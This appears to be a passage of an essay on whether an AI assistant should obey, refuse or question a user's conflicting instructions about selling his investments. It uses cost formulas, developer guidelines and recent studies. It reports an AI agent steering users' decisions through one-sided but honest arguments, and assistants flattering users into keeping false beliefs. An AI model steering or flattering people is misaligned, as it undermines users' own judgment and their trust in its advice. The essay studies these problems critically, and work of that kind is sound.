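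### Whether to obey, refuse or ask

Let *p* be the probability that the order is a mistake, *L* the loss if the assistant carries out a mistaken order, *H* the loss if it refuses a sound one, and *c* the loss from asking. As an illustration, suppose that *p* is 0.3, *L* is 100, *H* is 200 and *c* is 5, and that asking always resolves the doubt.

| | Expected cost | In this example |
|---|---|---|
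| Obey | *pL* | 30 |
| Refuse | (1 − *p*)*H* | 140 |
| Ask | *c* | 5 |

The assistant should ask, because with these losses asking has a lower expected loss than obeying whenever *p* is above *c*/*L*, or 5 percent, and a lower expected loss than refusing whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*H*, or 97.5 percent. If the assistant can't reach the man, it should refuse only when *p* is above *H*/(*L* + *H*), or two-thirds, because only then is the expected loss from obeying, *pL*, greater than the expected loss from refusing, (1 − *p*)*H*.

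The rule also implies that the assistant should not ask about everything. At the same *p* and *c*, asking is worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake would be more than *c*/*p*, or about 17. For most snack orders, the loss would be smaller.

Asking looks less attractive if it doesn't always work. Suppose the assistant's questions expose half of all mistaken orders, but also talk the man out of one sound order in ten. The average loss is then 15 from mistakes that slip through (0.3 × 0.5 × 100) and 14 from sound orders he abandons (0.7 × 0.1 × 200), and asking still adds 5. The total is 34, so the assistant would do better to obey without asking. In this example, talking him out of one more in every hundred sound orders cancels the benefit of catching nearly five more in every hundred mistaken ones.

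### The standard of error inside the numbers

For the misread fee, *p* is clearly defined as the chance that he would keep the fund if he knew what it charged. For panic, *p* depends on what counts as a mistake. Someone who thinks fear distorts judgment might put it at 0.9, while someone who thinks he has learned from the crash how little risk he can stand might put it at 0.1. If the assistant can't reach him, it should refuse at 0.9, where refusing has an expected loss of 20 and obeying 90. It should obey at 0.1, where obeying has an expected loss of 10 and refusing 180. No one could determine from his trading history which figure is right. And an analyst who accepts both of his instructions as sound judgments would say that neither is a mistake, so there is no such probability to estimate.

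The losses have the same difficulty. If the market recovers and selling costs him $60,000, an accountant might set *L* at that amount, while someone who judges welfare by how people feel would subtract the value of a year of better sleep. *H* could include only the money he would lose if the market kept falling, or also the indignity of being blocked by software from using his own savings.

The formula can't identify mistakes, but it can help an assistant act on a standard that somebody has already chosen. It also shows where the choice of standard matters. When asking is easy and works, the assistant should ask both when *p* is 0.1 and when it is 0.9.

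### A procedure that puts off the hard question

The economics suggests a way for the assistant to proceed without first deciding what the man truly wants:

1. Ask him factual questions before commenting on the order. What does he think the fund charges? When will he need the money? His answers would probably reveal the misread fee or the change of plan.
2. Correct anything he has wrong and explain what may follow from selling and from holding, without recommending either, as Bernheim's neutral adviser would.
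3. Remind him of last month's instruction and let him choose again.
4. If he understands his options and his instructions still conflict, don't tell him that one of them is what he really wants. Follow whatever rule he agreed to for such cases or, if there isn't one, his latest instruction.
5. Offer steps that are easier to undo.

The fourth step settles who decides about the man's money, but not whether selling is good for him. The best time to agree on a rule was a month ago, when the assistant could have asked what he meant by "never." He might have wanted a flat refusal or only a two-day wait, perhaps with an exception for illness in the family. His answers would still have favored his calm judgment, because he would have given them in a calm moment, but at least he would have known what he was agreeing to.

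The fifth step is hard because neither selling nor waiting is fully reversible. He misses a gain of $40,000 if he sells and the market rises by 10 percent before he buys back, and he loses $40,000 if he waits and it falls by another 10 percent. Selling half would limit either loss to $20,000 without anyone having to decide which instruction was right, but he may reasonably prefer to sell everything or nothing.

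The procedure takes time, which matters in a falling market. People also tire of questions, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants probably did, and someone whose assistant questions every purchase will soon approve them all without reading the questions.

More fundamentally, letting him choose again may change what he wants. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the man wavers and then decides to hold, he may grow more confident about holding, but he might have grown just as confident about selling if he had chosen that instead.

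### Honest advice can still decide the matter

The second step requires an assistant that can inform people without steering them, and a recent experiment suggests that honesty alone does not prevent steering. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the analysis of what causes what. Each specialist worked through a set of data with an AI agent, made four decisions about the analysis, and recommended whether to expand or end a policy. Each of the four decisions had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision and for the final recommendation, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

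They went along with the agent 86 percent of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers could correctly predict 82 percent of the final recommendations from the agent's leanings on those decisions alone, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterward, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

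Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't necessarily an error. The participants may have had no strong view and been happy to accept a good argument. But the panicking man's choice also has two defensible answers, and he probably knows less about investing than these specialists knew about data. He has more at stake, which might make him harder to sway. If it doesn't, an assistant that leans slightly toward holding could determine what happens to his savings, and he would sincerely describe the decision as his own.

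Developers could test whether an assistant steers users by randomly varying which option it explains first or argues for more strongly. If users' decisions follow the variation, the assistant is steering them, even if everything it tells them is true.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behavior it wants from them. The document calls for Claude to consider a person's immediate request, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. For the man with the savings, these considerations conflict. He is asking to sell, his deeper goal is a secure retirement, the money is his, and he is plainly distressed.

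Askell and colleagues rely on judgment rather than a formula to weigh these considerations. In one of their examples, a user wants a programming error fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. By analogy, Claude would warn the man and then sell. They also caution against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

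But other parts of the document could support holding him to his earlier instruction. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing and accept reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. The man did reflect, and he asked the assistant to restrain him. Respect for his autonomy doesn't settle the matter, since both instructions were his own decisions about his own money.

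To serve people's long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of the good, Claude can draw on what people have generally learned about treating one another well. For example, flattery and manipulation are widely seen as harmful, and moralizing as disrespectful. The user hasn't supplied these values, though few users would object to them.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" and their ability to customize the assistant, as far as was safe and feasible. A year later it reorganized the document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value gives an assistant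 more reason to ask the man about the fee than a commitment to his freedom alone would.

The revised document also addresses the case of a user who might later regret sending an angry email, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations like possible regret and help the user reflect. But the model should not act as though the user had already made the decision it predicts they will eventually reach.

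This is close to the procedure above, and it rules out one use of preference purification. A prediction that the man would hold if he were calm is a reason for the assistant to talk to him, but not to refuse. The assistant then has to choose between obeying and asking, and on the earlier figures it should ask whenever it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 5 percent. The passage helps less with last month's ban, which was an instruction he actually gave.

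OpenAI also added guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people intend. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to a user's history without letting it override the details of a request. That seems to favor today's order, unless the model treats the ban as a standing instruction rather than background.

Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to help a model with difficult cases. The complaint fits the angry email, since hardly anyone would mind a suggestion to wait before sending it. Deciding what an assistant should do is much harder when someone has waited, understood everything and still wants to sell.

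The two companies' positions are clearer on mistakes of fact. OpenAI said in an earlier announcement that it wanted its models to clarify users' assumptions and give critical feedback while "avoiding steering users with an agenda." According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include the man's belief about the fee.

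### What users approve of and what they regret

These documents describe what developers want, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in practice in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They had language models rate each conversation for three forms of what they call potential "disempowerment": the user might come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or hand over decisions that depend on personal values.

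Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. These rates are approximate. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

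When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what the person already thought, and seldom by inventing falsehoods. Users often asked for this agreement and built on it, but rarely tested it. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the patterns most often involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions.

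An assistant with this habit would serve the man badly twice, though he might be pleased with it both times. It would praise his discipline when he banned a sale, and a month later it would agree that the fund was robbing him.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs up more often than average.

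The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was well below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values. Some, for example, had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." But approval stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief.

So approval at the time was a poor guide to whether people would stand by what they did. This evidence is limited because the researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time. They also used regret as one of the signs of a harmful conversation, which partly explains the low ratings.

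The people with false beliefs are more worrying. Most of those Sharma and colleagues found in the main sample expressed no regret and kept their beliefs, even after some had ended relationships or lost money. These cases show that people can make bad decisions without regretting them, which adds to Bernheim's warning that regret doesn't prove a mistake. If the assistant had agreed with the man about the 2.5 percent fee, he might have sold his fund and been grateful to the assistant for years.

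This matters because developers use such judgments in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer and to favor honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgment or confirm a doubtful claim, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers chosen without it. The preference model therefore didn't make Claude more flattering, as raw ratings might have, but it did little to prevent disempowering answers.

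More recent models flatter people less. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to study how people seek personal guidance. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when advising on relationships, and that it improved in other areas too. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in October 2026 to reduce overly flattering language for people on its Free and Go plans.

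An assistant that flatters less won't necessarily handle mistakes better. It could correct the man about the fee, but it could also lecture him about panic when he understands the risk and no longer wants to bear it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record what users believed before they got advice, check those beliefs against the facts, and ask them for their verdict at the time and again a year later.
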